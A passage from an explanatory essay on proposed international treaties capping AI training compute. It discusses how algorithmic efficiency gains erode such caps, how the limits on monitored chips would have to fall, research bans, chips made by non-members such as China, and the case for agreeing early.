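| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 2.8 years |

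A cap might slow AI progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If a cap kept all runs small, developers would lose some of the benefit of the improvements that help large runs most.

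But Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only the initial training of language models, not other ways to improve them, such as giving them more time to reason before they answer. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size could suddenly undo about two years of planning.

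### Lowering the cap

Both treaties would let states lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and Miotti's requires them to review it at least once a year. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. After a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

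The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the original cap but only 27 days to reach the new one. To restore the two-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than 0.6 of an H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

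Their proposed agreement would therefore also ban research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training methods that use many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect those who report violations.

This would move the problem from chips, the easiest part of AI to control, to algorithms, one of the hardest. Scher and colleagues reply that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary computers might find a better method without attracting attention. A research ban would probably slow progress a lot, because most researchers obey the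 law and want to publish, but it couldn't guarantee stopping it.

### Chips made outside the agreement

An outsider that makes its own chips can escape both an export ban and the inspectors. If a plan doesn't include China, China is the most important case. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them, although export controls deny SMIC ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. These chips lag behind Nvidia's, but an outsider doesn't need to match the leading companies to exceed a low cap.

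Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, and 10,000 could do it in just over one. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about four months. Smugglers have brought far more than 10,000 chips into China. An agreement could therefore greatly reduce the number of chips outsiders have and still leave them enough to exceed the limit.

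That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. The gap gives members some time to discover the project and respond. But the gap shrinks as algorithms improve, so an outsider with a modest chip industry becomes more of a threat each year even if it never builds another factory.

### The case for agreeing early

Scher and colleagues' main reply to these problems is that states should agree soon. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to find and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues thought such centres probably didn't yet exist on a large scale in 2025.

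A cap on training also can't do much about a dangerous model that already exists. If people could use such a model to help design its successors, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a major problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their plan may already need stricter monitoring of how models are used than they proposed.

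Acting early would also require governments to give up valuable technology before they knew how dangerous it was. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept this. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a hotline between the two governments, exchanges of information about data centres, and advance notice of very large training runs. These would give each side some practice in checking what the other reports, though they would not limit anyone's compute.
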